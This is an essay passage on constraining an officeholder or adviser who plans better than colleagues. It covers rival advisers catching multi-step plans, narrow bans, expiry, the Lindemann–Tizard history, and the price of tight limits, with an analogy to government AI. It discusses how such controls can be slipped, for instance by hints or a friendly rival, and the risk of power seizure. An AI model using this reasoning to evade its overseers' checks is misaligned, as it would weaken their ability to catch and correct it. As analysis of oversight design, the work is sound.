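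Expiry and the rival adviser look the most useful of these safeguards. A long plan gives a rival several chances to catch it. Suppose he has an independent one-in-three chance of recognizing the purpose of each step, and ministers listen to him. All five steps then get through only 13 per cent of the time, though the whole plan may get through if he is the planner's friend.

A narrow ban might also hold against a better planner. If advisers may not recommend anyone for a post, an adviser can't fill the ministries with people who owe her their jobs. Ministers can enforce this without understanding her advice, because they only need to notice that she has named someone. She might still hint, but hints are less reliable, and a minister who knew the rule would have reason to question them.

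The physicist Frederick Lindemann had something like this influence in Britain. In the 1930s the chemist Henry Tizard led the scientists who made radar the core of the country's air defence. Lindemann preferred other schemes, but they outnumbered and overruled him, according to The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961). In 1940 his friend Winston Churchill brought him into government. Tizard lost his position and went on a mission to the United States. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), a report of lectures by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, says Tizard thought the trip was a way of getting rid of him.

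In 1942 Lindemann gave the cabinet estimates of how much working-class housing British bombers could destroy. Tizard and other scientists objected. According to Snow, Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high, and a survey after the war found it was ten times too high. The BBC's *Beware of experts* attributes Lindemann's success to one man having so much influence. Tizard was a rival of comparable ability, but he no longer had the standing to make ministers listen.

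Snow concluded that a lone scientist with power among non-scientists is dangerous "whoever he is". A reviewer in The Spectator (1962) agreed that Lindemann's judgement on strategy was poor but doubted that the story proved Snow's wider rule. The doubt is fair, because one bad adviser's case doesn't show that a wise adviser would also be dangerous. The rule is better defended as a precaution, because ministers who can't assess their adviser can't tell whether they have a wise one, so they need a second adviser either way.

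### The price of tight limits

Limits tight enough to constrain an officeholder who plans better than her colleagues may also remove the reason for appointing her. If a government approves only plans that ordinary ministers can understand, it will reject the ones that only she could have thought of.

This loss is smaller where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Mathematical proofs and engineering designs are sometimes like this, so an enhanced researcher could be very useful without much authority. A minister has no comparable way to check a pension reform that will take thirty years to show its effects.

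Suppose an unrestricted officeholder would bring benefits worth 100 a year, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster. Tight limits would cut the benefits to 60 and the chance to 0.2 per cent. The limits sacrifice 40 a year in benefits to remove 0.8 percentage points of risk, so they are worth having if a disaster would do more harm than 40/0.008 = 5,000, or fifty years of full benefits. A seizure of power would probably do that much harm, but a failed road scheme would not.

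Limits could also create some of the hostility they guard against. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that enhanced people would face persecution and become antisocial or reckless in response. Rules that cover everyone who holds a given post, enhanced or not, would reduce this risk.

Competition with rival governments may lead a country to loosen these safeguards. Forethought concedes that rules for government AI could slow its adoption, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. A country that relied on enhanced advisers would face the same pressure to give them more freedom. Ministers could resist it more easily for decisions that take years than for those that take hours, because a second opinion or a yearly renewal vote would add little to the time a slow decision already takes.
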